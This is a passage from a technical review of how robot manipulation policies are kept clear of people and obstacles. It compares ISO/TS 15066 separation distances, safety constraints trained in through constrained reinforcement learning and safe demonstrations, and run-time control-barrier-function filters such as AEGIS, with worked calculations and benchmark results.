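None of these formulas shows how to choose a limit of 0.10 m rather than 0.05 m or 1 m. Industrial robot safety uses a method called speed and separation monitoring to calculate it. The robot may move near a person while the distance between them is larger than a protective separation distance $S_p$, and it must stop when the distance is smaller. The method comes from the 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain that the specification filled a gap in the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, which did not address collaborative robots.

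The second edition of ISO 10218-2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), includes most of the specification's requirements. It has a clause on speed and separation monitoring and a normative annex on the separation distance, so the distance is now a requirement of the standard. The standard applies to industrial workplaces that bar or restrict public access, where the people near the robot are working adults. Most VLA benchmarks are set in kitchens and living rooms, which are outside its scope, but the calculation works there too.

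Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, applied the formula from ISO/TS 15066 to a KUKA arm:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Their arm moved at up to 1 m/s and took 0.1 s to react to a stop signal and another 0.43 s to stop. The table uses these values for a hand moving at 1.6 m/s, the specification's default for a person's walking speed, and for a hazard moving at 50 mm/s, as in Agarwal's benchmark. The formula is meant for people, so the hazard case is outside its intended use.

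| Term | What it covers | Hand at 1.6 m/s | Hazard at 50 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Distance the hazard moves while the arm reacts and stops (0.53 s) | 0.848 m | 0.027 m |
| $S_r$ | Distance the arm moves before it starts to brake | 0.100 m | 0.100 m |
| $S_s$ | Distance the arm moves while braking, at half its speed on average | 0.215 m | 0.215 m |
| $C$ | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0 | 0 |
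| $Z_d$ | Error in the hazard's measured position | 0 | 0 |
| $Z_r$ | Error in the robot's measured position | 0.0001 m | 0.0001 m |
| $S_p$ | Protective separation distance | **1.16 m** | **0.34 m** |

Svarny and colleagues get 1.17 m because they round each term first. They set $C$ to zero because nobody could enter their workspace undetected, and they account for the thickness of body parts separately. In a set-up where these conditions don't hold, these terms add directly to the distance.

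The fixed limit of 0.05 m from the VLA-Arena example is about a seventh of the distance required for the slow hazard and less than a twentieth of that required for the hand. The required distance depends as much on the robot as on the hazard. The next table assumes that braking time is proportional to the arm's speed. Its last row uses the 0.843 s that can pass between π0.5's camera image and the end of the resulting action chunk.

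| Arm speed and reaction time | Hand at 1.6 m/s | Hazard at 50 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s, 0.1 s | 1.16 m | 0.34 m |
| 0.25 m/s, 0.1 s | 0.37 m | 0.05 m |
| 0.25 m/s, 0.843 s | 1.75 m | 0.27 m |

A margin of 0.05 m is right in one of the six cases, where the hazard and the arm are both slow and the stopping system is fast. If the policy itself has to detect the hazard, the margin must be more than five times as large, even for the slow hazard.

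The comparison is a little unfair because the fixed limit marks a violation and isn't a signal to brake, but it shows where the two views of specification disagree. Suppose a hand rushes towards a slow arm that reacts in 0.1 s, then turns away at 0.10 m. Under the fixed limit, there was no violation. Measured against $S_p$, the margin was −0.27 m, because the arm could no longer have stopped in time if the hand had kept coming. The fixed limit suits someone who wants to count accidents, but finding out whether the policy was safe or lucky requires the margin against $S_p$, even though it also penalises many encounters that end harmlessly.

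In STL, speed and separation monitoring is another response rule, with a trigger distance that changes with speed:

$$G\big(d \ge S_p \;\lor\; F_{[0,\,T_r+T_s]}\,(v_r = 0)\big)$$

Here $v_r$ is the arm's speed, $T_r$ its reaction time and $T_s$ its stopping time. A weak until operator can again prevent the arm from restarting too early. Unlike a plain distance rule, this form is not violated when a person or other moving hazard approaches an arm that has already stopped.

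The formula also works in reverse. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) uses it to calculate the highest speed at which the robot may approach a person. Without the error terms, and with a fixed stopping time, the limit is

$$v_r \le \frac{d - v_h\,(T_r + T_s)}{T_r + T_s/2}$$

where $v_h$ is the hazard's speed. With Svarny and colleagues' timings, the arm may approach at 0.48 m/s when the hand is 1 m away and must stop at 0.85 m. With the slow hazard, it may still approach at 0.55 m/s from 0.2 m away. A simpler scheme, in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), raises the robot's speed in a straight line from zero at the edge of an inner zone to normal at the edge of an outer one.

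### Who picks the numbers, and who measures them

People still choose the thresholds. The 0.3 m, 0.25 m/s and 0.5 s in the response rule are no less arbitrary than VLA-Arena's 5 cm. Even $S_p$ depends on a conventional walking speed, and a hand can move faster than that. But a margin makes these choices easier to revise. If the published margin for "at least 0.10 m apart" is 0.03 m, anyone can work out that the episode passes every limit up to 0.13 m and fails every stricter one. They couldn't do this from a "safe" label alone. Rechecking an episode against a rule with several thresholds requires the full recording.

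The choice of threshold may also matter less than it seems. SafeManip varied seven predicate thresholds one at a time, and only the tolerance for contact changed any verdict on the human demonstrations. But careful demonstrators rarely come near a limit, so the thresholds could matter more for policies that do.

Measurement is a harder problem. In simulation, SafeManip's monitor can read contacts, positions and velocities that the policy never receives, but on a real robot, sensors have to measure them. Marvel and Norcross (2016) use external observer systems built into the work area for this in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*. A robot in a home is unlikely to have such systems.

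Speed is especially difficult to measure because a camera system calculates it from changes in position. If two position readings 50 ms apart can each be wrong by 1 cm, the speed can be wrong by 0.4 m/s. Over the 0.53 s that Svarny and colleagues' arm needs to react and stop, that is an error of 0.21 m in $S_p$. This is a good reason to assume 1.6 m/s whenever the measurement is poor, even though it increases the required separation.

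The reaction time must also be a worst-case value. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that the standards for safety-related control systems require worst-case computing times and an allowance for hardware faults. The 343 ms that Agarwal measured for π0.5 is a typical time on one laptop processor, so $S_p$ for a policy that has to react by itself would be larger than the value in the table.

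### Too far apart to work together

The strongest practical objection is that distances like these rule out close collaboration. A separation of 1.16 m is more than the 0.8 m reach of Svarny and colleagues' arm. If a person and the robot share a table, the robot will spend much of its time standing still, and a policy that follows the rule perfectly will stay safe but usually fail to complete its task.

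Better hardware shortens the required distance. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates only 0.236 m, before sensor errors, for a robot that reacts in 4 ms and stops in 0.1 s. The example seems optimistic, because it combines a speed of 5 m/s with a stopping distance of 5 cm. Steady braking from that speed would take 25 cm and raise the total to 0.44 m, still far less than 1.16 m. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* proposes distinguishing people from machines, so that the robot can keep a shorter distance from machines. Mistaking a person for a machine would then remove the protection of the longer distance.

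Svarny and colleagues permitted some contact, using the second method in ISO/TS 15066, power and force limiting. It allows a moving robot to touch a person if the force and pressure stay below limits for each part of the body. The researchers calculated that their arm could safely hit a person's chest at up to 0.50 m/s, and chose 0.42 m/s to be cautious. The arm slowed to that speed when any tracked part of the upper body came within 1.33 m and stopped only when the head came within 0.60 m. In a mock pick-and-place task where a person kept reaching in to replace an object, this was the fastest of the five protective schemes they tried.

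A benchmark could write this as two STL rules, one for the head and one for the rest of the body, but it would have to track which body part is near the arm. The speed limit also depends on what the robot is holding. The calculation assumes the arm presses on at least one square centimetre of skin, and a knife tip is much smaller than that.

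## The view that the policy should learn the constraint

The protective distances in ISO/TS 15066 are large partly because they are calculated as if the arm does not react to a person until it has to brake. A waiter crossing a crowded room steers around people much earlier and so rarely has to stop. Some researchers want robot policies to do the same. They think training should build avoidance into the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the commands it issues are already safe.

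### The case for training

A program that checks commands at run time usually checks one command, or one chunk of commands, at a time. If a mug slides between a spoon and the bowl it belongs in, the program can stop the arm or push it sideways. Waiting for the mug to pass, or approaching the bowl from the other side, is a decision about the task, which training can shape because it scores whole episodes.

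A trained policy also needs no separate hazard detector. A run-time check needs the mug's position, which on a real robot takes calibrated cameras and a program that recognises mugs. During training, the simulator can give the learning algorithm every position and contact, while the finished policy works from its ordinary camera images. Computing a command takes no longer than before, since training changes the values of the weights but not their number. But the policy's delay remains, so it still can't react to a hand that changes course mid-chunk.

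*DetAug* (O'Mahoney, Zoellner and Havoutis, 2026) provides evidence for the first of these arguments. It uses SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that adds stationary obstacles to LIBERO scenes. Two methods that correct a finished policy at run time, AEGIS and CAPE, avoided collisions in 64% and 75% of episodes but reached the goal without a collision in only 27% and 31%. Many episodes timed out because the policy had never learned a detour and the correction could only adjust movements the policy had already learned. When O'Mahoney and colleagues added random detours to the training demonstrations, the policy reached the goal without a collision in 52% of episodes.

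Their policy still relies on a run-time check. It proposes 32 detours, and a program given the obstacle's shape picks the one with the least collision. A policy trained on detours around specific obstacles, which also received the obstacle's shape as input, reached only 20%. The experiment therefore supports teaching detours in training, but not relying on the policy alone.

### Learning from penalties

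There are two main ways to put avoidance into the weights: penalise violations while the policy practises, or give it only safe demonstrations to copy. (Preference tuning, which trains on labels of safer and less safe behaviour, is a third.)

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, penalised violations by constrained reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy tries out actions in a simulator, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The constrained version also tracks a cost and tries to keep its average below a limit. SafeVLA's robot is a simulated mobile robot with one arm that moves through furnished homes and has to find an object, pick one up, or do both. It starts with a policy trained by imitation, and each round of further training has four steps:

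1. The policy runs a batch of episodes. The simulator records the reward and adds a cost of 1 for each constraint that the robot violates at each step. If a violation takes several steps to unfold, such as knocking over a vase while lifting the cup next to it, only the last step carries the cost.
2. For each action, the algorithm estimates two advantages. The reward advantage $\hat A^r$ is how much more reward followed than the policy usually gets from that situation. The cost advantage $\hat A^c$ is the same for cost.
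3. The algorithm combines the two, using a number $\lambda$ called the Lagrange multiplier, and makes actions with a positive result more likely:

$$\hat A = \frac{\hat A^r - \lambda \hat A^c}{1+\lambda}$$

4. It then adjusts the multiplier according to how far the average cost $J_c$ is above or below the limit $d$:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

The multiplier is the penalty for a violation, in units of reward. It rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. This answers Ray and colleagues' complaint that a designer can't calculate the right penalty before training, because the penalty is adjusted during training.

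In SafeVLA, $\lambda$ starts at 0.001 and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.035. For the task of finding an object, the limit was 20% of the cost of FLaRe, an earlier method that trains the same starting policy for task success alone. FLaRe's cost was 11.6, so the limit was 2.32. The starting policy had an average cost of 13.5 in testing. If its cost in the first batch of training is the same, the first update is

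$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = 0.001 + 0.035 \times (13.5 - 2.32) = 0.392$$

As a hypothetical example, a shortcut past a shelf of glasses has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2. For the next table, we assume that the average cost is still 13.5 at the second update.

| | Multiplier $\lambda$ | Combined advantage of the shortcut | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.001 | +1.00 | Takes the shortcut more often |
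| After one update | 0.392 | +0.15 | Takes it slightly more often |
| After two updates | 0.784 | −0.32 | Takes it less often |

The multiplier can rise much faster than it falls. Even if the policy stops violating the constraint, each update lowers $\lambda$ by only $0.035 \times 2.32 = 0.081$, so undoing the first update takes five batches without violations. This helps to explain the training curves that Zhang and colleagues report, in which the cost usually fell below the limit within about the first million of 15 million steps. Most of the remaining training kept it there while success improved.

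### What the 83.58% measures

SafeVLA reduced cumulative cost by 83.58% and raised success by 3.85% compared with FLaRe. The table gives the success rate, then the average cost per episode. An episode with a violation can still count as a success.

| Task | Starting policy | FLaRe | FLaRe with a fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 43.0%, 13.5 | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
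| Pick up an object | 86.0%, 10.3 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 14.0%, 14.0 | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

The 83.58% is the reduction in the sum of the three costs, from 62.8 to 10.3, and two thirds of that reduction comes from the last task. The 3.85% is a relative increase in the average success rate, from 78% to 81%. With about 540 test episodes in total, a gain of three percentage points could easily be chance, but the results are good evidence that success didn't fall much.

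The size of the cost reduction depends partly on the chosen limit. If the limit is 20% of FLaRe's cost, a policy that just meets it has reduced the cost by 80%. SafeVLA met such a limit in all three tasks without reducing success. The fixed penalty left the cost above 20% of FLaRe's in all three and lowered success in two. Meeting the limit doesn't make the robot safe in any ordinary sense, since it still averaged eight violations per episode in the last task.

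SafeVLA has five types of hazard, none of which moves by itself: tight corners, previously seen obstacles that are now out of view, groups of fragile objects, objects in precarious positions such as a knife on the edge of a table, and dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. Objects can fall, but only after the robot disturbs them. The robot's actions are also coarse, such as driving 20 cm forward or moving the arm by 2 or 10 cm. SafeVLA shows that a large policy can learn constraints from penalties, but not whether it can learn to avoid something that approaches the robot.

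### Practising in a video model

In constrained reinforcement learning, a policy learns which actions cause collisions by trying them. Collisions are harmless in a simulator but expensive on a real arm, and nobody has an accurate simulator of every kitchen. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves this trial and error into a world model, a neural network that predicts the next video frames from the current image and the robot's commands.

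From one starting image, the policy produces 16 attempts at the task, and the world model generates a video of each. One small network scores the frames for success. Another predicts, for each of the eight commands in a chunk, the probability that the robot touches the obstacle. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a long harmless stretch doesn't lower the cost of a short collision. The algorithm compares each attempt with its group's average and, as in SafeVLA, uses a multiplier, with a cost limit of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05.

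The world model and the contact predictor need examples of collisions, but only from a fixed set of 750 simulated episodes for each group of four tasks. By comparison, SafeVLA's algorithm went through 4,282 unsafe episodes in one such group.

*SafeDojo* compares these methods on SafeLIBERO, starting from an OpenVLA-OFT policy already trained on collision-free demonstrations. At Level I, the obstacle is near the target. At Level II, which the policies did not train on, it is farther away but in the arm's path. The collision rates below are averages of the published per-task results.

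| | Level I: success | Safe success | Collision rate | Level II: success | Safe success | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52.1% | 39.0% | 36.1% | 52.1% | 43.4% | 29.4% |
| With the AEGIS filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 18.5% | 33.1% | 30.5% | 11.5% |
| SafeVLA's method | 54.3% | 45.0% | 28.8% | 56.5% | 49.5% | 24.1% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 27.3% | 57.0% | 49.6% | 26.3% |

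Both trained policies have more safe successes than the starting policy and far more than the filter, but they still collide in about a quarter of episodes. SafeDojo's training reduced collisions by nine percentage points on the layouts used in training, but by only three on new ones. Much of SafeDojo's lead in safe successes comes from completing more tasks.

The multiplier also worked less well than the theory suggests. SafeDojo makes only 20 to 100 policy updates, and an average predicted cost of 0.5 raises the multiplier by just 0.015 per update, so the starting value matters a great deal. On one task, safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. With the same starting value, an adjustable multiplier gave 48% and a fixed one 46%, a difference of one episode in 50. The designer still has to guess the penalty, at least when training is this short.

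All the obstacles in SafeLIBERO are stationary. A world model could be particularly useful for moving hazards because, unlike a scripted hand, a hand in a predicted video can react to the robot. To predict these reactions well, the model would have to train on recordings of people reaching around robots, and SafeDojo's training data includes none.

### Copying demonstrations that never collide

The other method changes the training data rather than the learning algorithm. The demonstrations used in ordinary imitation learning don't include dodging hazards, so Cui and colleagues built the LIBERO-Safety training set using a motion planner, CuRobo, as the demonstrator.

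A person specifies only the key positions of the gripper relative to the target object, typically just before the grasp, at the grasp, just before the release and at the release. This takes 1.8 minutes per task, compared with 7.4 minutes for steering the arm through it by remote control. The software creates five variants of each position and picks one at random for every stage, so four stages give 625 combinations. CuRobo then connects them with a path on which neither the arm nor the object it carries touches an obstacle:

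$$\mathcal{A}(x(t)) \cap \mathcal{O} = \emptyset \quad \text{for all } t$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(x(t))$ is the space that the arm and its load occupy at time $t$, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the space that the obstacles occupy. The formula treats the obstacles as fixed. For a moving obstacle, $\mathcal{O}$ has to change with time. A planner that is given the hazard's scripted motion can dodge before the camera image shows where the hazard is going, but a policy whose only input is images can't reproduce that early dodge.

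Cui and colleagues generated 500 demonstrations for each of 40 tasks. After people screened out the bad ones, the team fine-tuned eight policies on the remaining 19,664. The tasks belong to four suites: grasping objects by the right part, working with a person, avoiding obstacles on a table, and avoiding a human hand that holds an object. In the two avoidance suites, the obstacles are stationary in the first tier, moving in the second and unfamiliar in the third.

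Safe demonstrations seem to reduce collisions substantially. When π0.5 trained on demonstrations without obstacles, it collided in 60.3% of episodes and succeeded in 18.7%. After training on the safe set, it collided in 2.7% of episodes with stationary obstacles on the table and 10.0% of those with unfamiliar hands. Cui and colleagues don't specify which tasks the 60.3% covers, so the exact reduction is uncertain, but the choice of tasks alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

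There is also some evidence that the policy learned to respond to obstacles and didn't just memorise curved paths. When Cui and colleagues removed the obstacles from the table, π0.5 moved straight to the target, although its demonstrations in that suite curved around them.

### Stationary and moving tiers

Success in LIBERO-Safety always means safe success:

| Policy | Table, stationary | Table, moving | Hand, stationary | Hand, moving |
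|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 13.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 20.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 65.3% | 41.3% | 61.3% | 50.7% |
| π0 | 0.7% | 10.7% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| π0.5 | 58.0% | 62.7% | 55.3% | 58.7% |
| UniVLA | 38.7% | 33.3% | 18.0% | 30.0% |
| VLA-JEPA | 52.7% | 48.0% | 44.7% | 53.3% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 53.3% | 46.0% | 50.7% | 52.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 55.3% | 48.7% | 50.7% | 54.7% |

Motion had no consistent effect. On the table, six of the eight policies did worse with moving obstacles, but with hands, seven of the eight did better. OpenVLA-OFT's drop from 65.3% to 41.3% is large, but π0.5's rise from 58.0% to 62.7% is only seven episodes out of 150, too few to show that motion helped.

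The two tiers also contain different tasks, so a moving tier with easier grasps could have a higher success rate even if the obstacles are harder to avoid. A moving hazard may also leave the arm's path, as Agarwal's results showed. A fair comparison would run the same tasks twice, once with the hazard's script switched off.

More importantly, the moving tier was part of the training data. Cui and colleagues withheld only the third tier, which has new objects and hand postures but no new kind of motion. The 62.7% therefore shows that π0.5 can often cope with the kinds of motion in its demonstrations, but it is little evidence of how the policy would handle a hand that suddenly turns back. UBDDL, the benchmark's task language, supports straight and circular paths, so a laboratory could easily test unfamiliar motion by training on one and testing on the other.

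π0.5 handled new shapes fairly well, succeeding in 56.7% of episodes with unfamiliar obstacles on the table and 51.3% with unfamiliar hands, not much below its results for familiar ones. Rearranging the objects had a larger effect on safety. In the stationary table tier, it raised the collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%, while new obstacle shapes raised it only to 3.3%. Rearrangement barely changed the success rate, which went from 58.0% to 56.3%. The policy may have learned where obstacles usually are better than it learned to avoid them wherever they appear.

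### More demonstrations, slightly fewer collisions

If safe demonstrations work, more of them should work better. Cui and colleagues tested this on the tier with unfamiliar hands:

| | Success rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 50 demonstrations per task | 48.9% | 12.7% |
| π0.5, 500 demonstrations per task | 51.3% | 10.0% |
| CuRobo, with full knowledge of the scene | 87.0% | 0.0% |

Ten times as much data reduced collisions by about a fifth. OpenVLA-OFT's collision rate fell more, from 20.0% to 11.7%. Two data points are too few to establish a trend, but if each further tenfold increase had the same effect, reaching a collision rate of 1% would take between four and ten more increases. More data may not always help. The fine-tuned baseline in *VLA-Stem* (2026), which copies planned detours, did best with 1,500 demonstrations and worse with 2,000.

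Most of the remaining failures happen without a collision. With stationary obstacles on the table, π0.5 failed in 42.0% of episodes but collided in 2.7%, so more than nine in ten failures involved no collision. With unfamiliar hands, the share was about eight in ten. Cui and colleagues describe arms that stop and don't resume, swing back and forth until time runs out, or reach a position from which they can't continue. Some policies also pick up the wrong object without colliding with anything.

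This is good for the safety of people near the robot, but it weakens the argument that a trained policy avoids the stalling of run-time filters. CuRobo solved 87.0% of the tasks, so most of them had a safe solution. The policy had learned to stay away from the obstacle more reliably than to get past it.

### The missing guarantee

The main objection to this view is that learned avoidance doesn't guarantee safety. *VLSA* (2025), which introduced the AEGIS filter, argues that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective. The trained policy has no hard limit on its commands. *VLPSA* (2026) adds that training on scenes full of obstacles takes a lot of resources and that the policy becomes less safe when the layout or the shape of the obstacles changes.

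Without a guarantee, the only evidence that a policy is safe is its record in test episodes. A policy that completes 150 episodes without a collision could still have a true collision rate of 2%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 collision-free episodes, and the result holds only for hazards like those in the test. SafeVLA's results also depend heavily on the hazards in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with the same algorithm in single rooms without the five special hazards, the safety cost of finding an object was 5.01 instead of 1.85.

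One reply is to make training more varied and check that the behaviour transfers. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting and materials in their scenes, SafeVLA's average cost stayed well below FLaRe's cost in unchanged scenes. They also asked a language model to propose five types of violation that were not used in training. The cost of these was 0.53 per episode for SafeVLA and 11.14 for FLaRe. But the original five types already covered at least 95% of the violations that each new type flagged, so few of these violations were new.

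Another reply accepts that a limit on average cost is too weak and changes what the policy learns. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, train a second network, the critic, to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state. With the time discount left out, the quantity it estimates is

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t)$$

where $\ell$ is a safety margin like those of signal temporal logic, positive when the state is safe. $V$ is the worst margin that the robot will reach if it behaves as well as possible from now on. An arm moving at 1 m/s towards a cup 0.2 m away has a positive margin, but Svarny and colleagues' arm travels 0.215 m while braking from that speed. Unless it can swerve, $V$ is already negative.

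ShieldVLA trains the policy only for reward when the critic's estimate is well above zero, and only for safety otherwise. It therefore needs no multiplier to balance collisions against task progress in the same update. Tayal and Nambi report that, averaged over five navigation and manipulation environments, ShieldVLA has 57% lower safety cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. The trained policy runs without the critic.

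The definition of $V$ is strict, but the critic only estimates it, so Tayal and Nambi report safety as a measured result, not a proven one. The margins are also estimates, produced by a vision-language model that rates camera frames on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. None of the five standard questions covers whether the obstacle is heading towards the robot.

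Supporters of training can also point out that a filter's guarantee depends on its inputs. *SafeDojo* argues that control barrier functions need precise geometry and camera calibration, which are impractical outside the laboratory. If the detector misses a hand, the filter can't account for it. This is a fair criticism of filters, but it doesn't make a learned policy safer when a hazard moves in a way that its training didn't include.

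Few of these researchers claim that training is enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues ultimately want a layered system that includes physical safety measures. *SafeDojo* states that meeting the cost limit in the world model doesn't show that the robot will meet it in deployment, and recommends adding run-time monitoring and human oversight.

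## The view that commands should be checked at run time

A runtime safety filter is a program between the policy and the robot that alters commands that would break a constraint. People who favour these filters accept that training can make a policy more careful, but they argue that nobody can find a rule such as "stay 5 cm away from the glass" among billions of weights, so nobody can check that the policy will follow it. They would rather write the rule into a short, separate program and pass every command through it.

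A filter that checks commands at run time needs only the commanded motion and an estimate of where the hazard is. A laboratory can therefore replace the policy without changing the filter, as long as the new policy issues the same kind of command. SafeVLA, by comparison, needed 15 million training steps to train its constraints into one policy.

A filter can also protect an object that nobody thought of during training. If a visitor puts a cup of hot tea next to the robot, a person or a vision model can name the cup and a detector can locate it. On the laptop Agarwal used, naming and detection together took about 1.6 s. The rule is also explicit, so an engineer can read and edit the minimum distance in the program and log how close the arm came at every step.

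Checking commands at run time also helps when the hazard moves, because a filter can correct the eighth command of a chunk if the mug has moved since the first.

### From a safe distance to a speed limit

Most of these filters use a control barrier function. Say the gripper is at position $x$, the hazard is at $o$, and the rule is that they stay at least $r$ apart. The function

$$h(x) = \lVert x - o \rVert - r$$

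is positive while there is room to spare and zero at the limit. The positions with $h \ge 0$ form the safe set.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the method back to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays inside such a set exactly when $h$ never decreases at the boundary. On its own, this is a poor rule for a robot, because it permits any speed until the gripper reaches the boundary and then requires it to stop dead. The modern condition applies everywhere in the safe set:

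$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number called the gain. The general theory also allows curves instead of the straight line $\alpha h$. With a gain of 10 per second, a gripper 100 mm from the boundary may approach it at up to 1 m/s. At 20 mm the limit is 0.2 m/s, and at the boundary the gripper may not move any closer.

The proof that this is enough takes one step. The derivative of $h\,e^{\alpha t}$ is $(\dot h + \alpha h)\,e^{\alpha t}$, which the condition keeps at zero or above. The product therefore never falls, and

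$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

A gripper that starts in the safe set can approach the boundary but can't cross it. If a disturbance pushes it across, $h$ becomes negative and the same condition requires the gripper to move back toward the safe set.

To turn the condition into a filter, suppose that the hazard is stationary and the gripper moves exactly as commanded, with velocity $u$. Then $\dot h = n \cdot u$, where $n$ is the direction from the hazard to the gripper, scaled to length one. The policy proposes a velocity $u_{\text{nom}}$, and the filter computes the permitted velocity closest to it:

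$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad n \cdot u \ge -\alpha h$$

This is a quadratic program, which means that the quantity to minimise is a sum of squares and the constraint is linear. Computers solve small ones in milliseconds. With a single hazard, there is even a formula for the answer:

$$u^\star = u_{\text{nom}} + \max\big(0,\; -\alpha h - n \cdot u_{\text{nom}}\big)\, n$$

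If the policy's command already satisfies the constraint, the filter does not change it. Otherwise, the filter adds just enough velocity away from the hazard to satisfy it. For example, suppose the gripper is 20 mm outside the limit and the policy commands it to move at 0.4 m/s towards a mug and 0.3 m/s sideways. The filter cuts the approach to 0.2 m/s and keeps the sideways motion.

If the policy moves the gripper straight toward the mug, there is no sideways motion to keep, so the gripper slows to a stop in front of it.

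### Adding the hazard's own velocity

When the hazard moves with velocity $\dot o$, the distance depends on both motions, so $\dot h = n \cdot (u - \dot o)$. The constraint becomes

$$n \cdot u \ge -\alpha h + n \cdot \dot o$$

*Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (Molnar, Kiss and colleagues, 2021) proves that this version keeps the robot safe if the controller has the hazard's exact position and velocity. The VLA filters described below leave out the last term.

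A one-dimensional example shows what the omission costs. A hazard approaches along a line at speed $v$ while the policy keeps driving the gripper towards it. The filter without the velocity term makes the gripper retreat at speed $-\alpha h$, which means that the retreat begins only once $h$ is negative. The gap then follows

$$\dot h = -\alpha h - v, \qquad h(t) = -\frac{v}{\alpha} + \Big(h(0) + \frac{v}{\alpha}\Big)e^{-\alpha t}$$

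and settles at $-v/\alpha$. With a gain of 10, a hazard moving at 50 mm/s ends up 5 mm inside the margin. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s ends up 160 mm inside, so if the margin is 100 mm, the hand hits the gripper. Ames (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, gives the general result: under a disturbance, a barrier condition keeps the system inside a relaxed version of the safe set instead of the original one.

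With the velocity term, the gripper has to retreat at $v - \alpha h$. The gap then follows $\dot h = -\alpha h$ and never crosses zero. The gripper stops advancing when the hazard is still $v/\alpha$ outside the margin and backs away from then on. In this example, the term has the same effect as enlarging the margin by $v/\alpha$. A designer who knows the hazard's top speed could therefore leave the term out and add 5 mm to the margin for the slow hazard or 160 mm for the hand.

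A higher gain reduces the error only slightly. If the robot receives 20 commands per second, a gain above 20 would let the gripper cross the boundary in one step. At a gain of 20, the hand would still end up 80 mm inside the margin.

The example also assumes that the arm can retreat as fast as the hand approaches. Svarny and colleagues' arm moved at up to 1 m/s. With the velocity term, it would begin to retreat when the hand was 160 mm outside the margin and reach full speed at 60 mm. After that, no permitted command exists, because the gap keeps closing at 0.6 m/s even at full speed. The hand crosses the margin a tenth of a second later. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of conflict, in which the safety constraint and the motor limits leave the quadratic program without a solution.

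In practice, the filter has only estimates of the hazard's position and velocity, so Molnar and colleagues assume the worst error within known bounds. In one dimension, a position error of up to $\varepsilon_p$ and a speed error of up to $\varepsilon_v$ require an extra margin of $\varepsilon_p + \varepsilon_v/\alpha$. If a camera's estimates could be off by 10 mm in position and 0.4 m/s in speed, the filter would need another 50 mm of margin.

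A designer who has no velocity estimate can require the condition to hold for the worst possible motion. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) sets out this version for disturbances in general. For a hand that may move at 1.6 m/s in any direction, this means keeping the extra 160 mm even when the hand is moving away. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, instead use a barrier function that accounts for the person's acceleration and predicts the smallest distance that would occur during a worst-case stop.

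### AEGIS

The AEGIS filter from *VLSA* (December 2025) applies the stationary version of this method to VLA policies. Most of its work is finding out what to avoid:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to get in the robot's way.
2. A detector called Grounding DINO finds that object in the image.
3. Depth measurements from two cameras turn the region into a cloud of points in space. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre and keeps the largest cluster.
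4. An algorithm fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points. Another ellipsoid covers the gripper.
5. At every control step, a quadratic program with a gain of 10 adjusts the gripper's motion to keep the two ellipsoids apart.

The distance between two ellipsoids has no simple formula, so AEGIS uses a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid. It defines $h$ as the distance from this plane to the hazard's ellipsoid. If $h$ is positive, the plane lies between the two ellipsoids and they can't overlap. The program can also roll the plane around the gripper so that it doesn't forbid more movement than necessary. Solving the program takes 0.356 ms per step, about a fiftieth of the policy's computing time.

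The first four steps happen once, at the start of the episode, and the hazard's ellipsoid stays fixed after that. AEGIS also guards against only one object, so if a mug and a hand are both in the way, the vision-language model has to select one of them.

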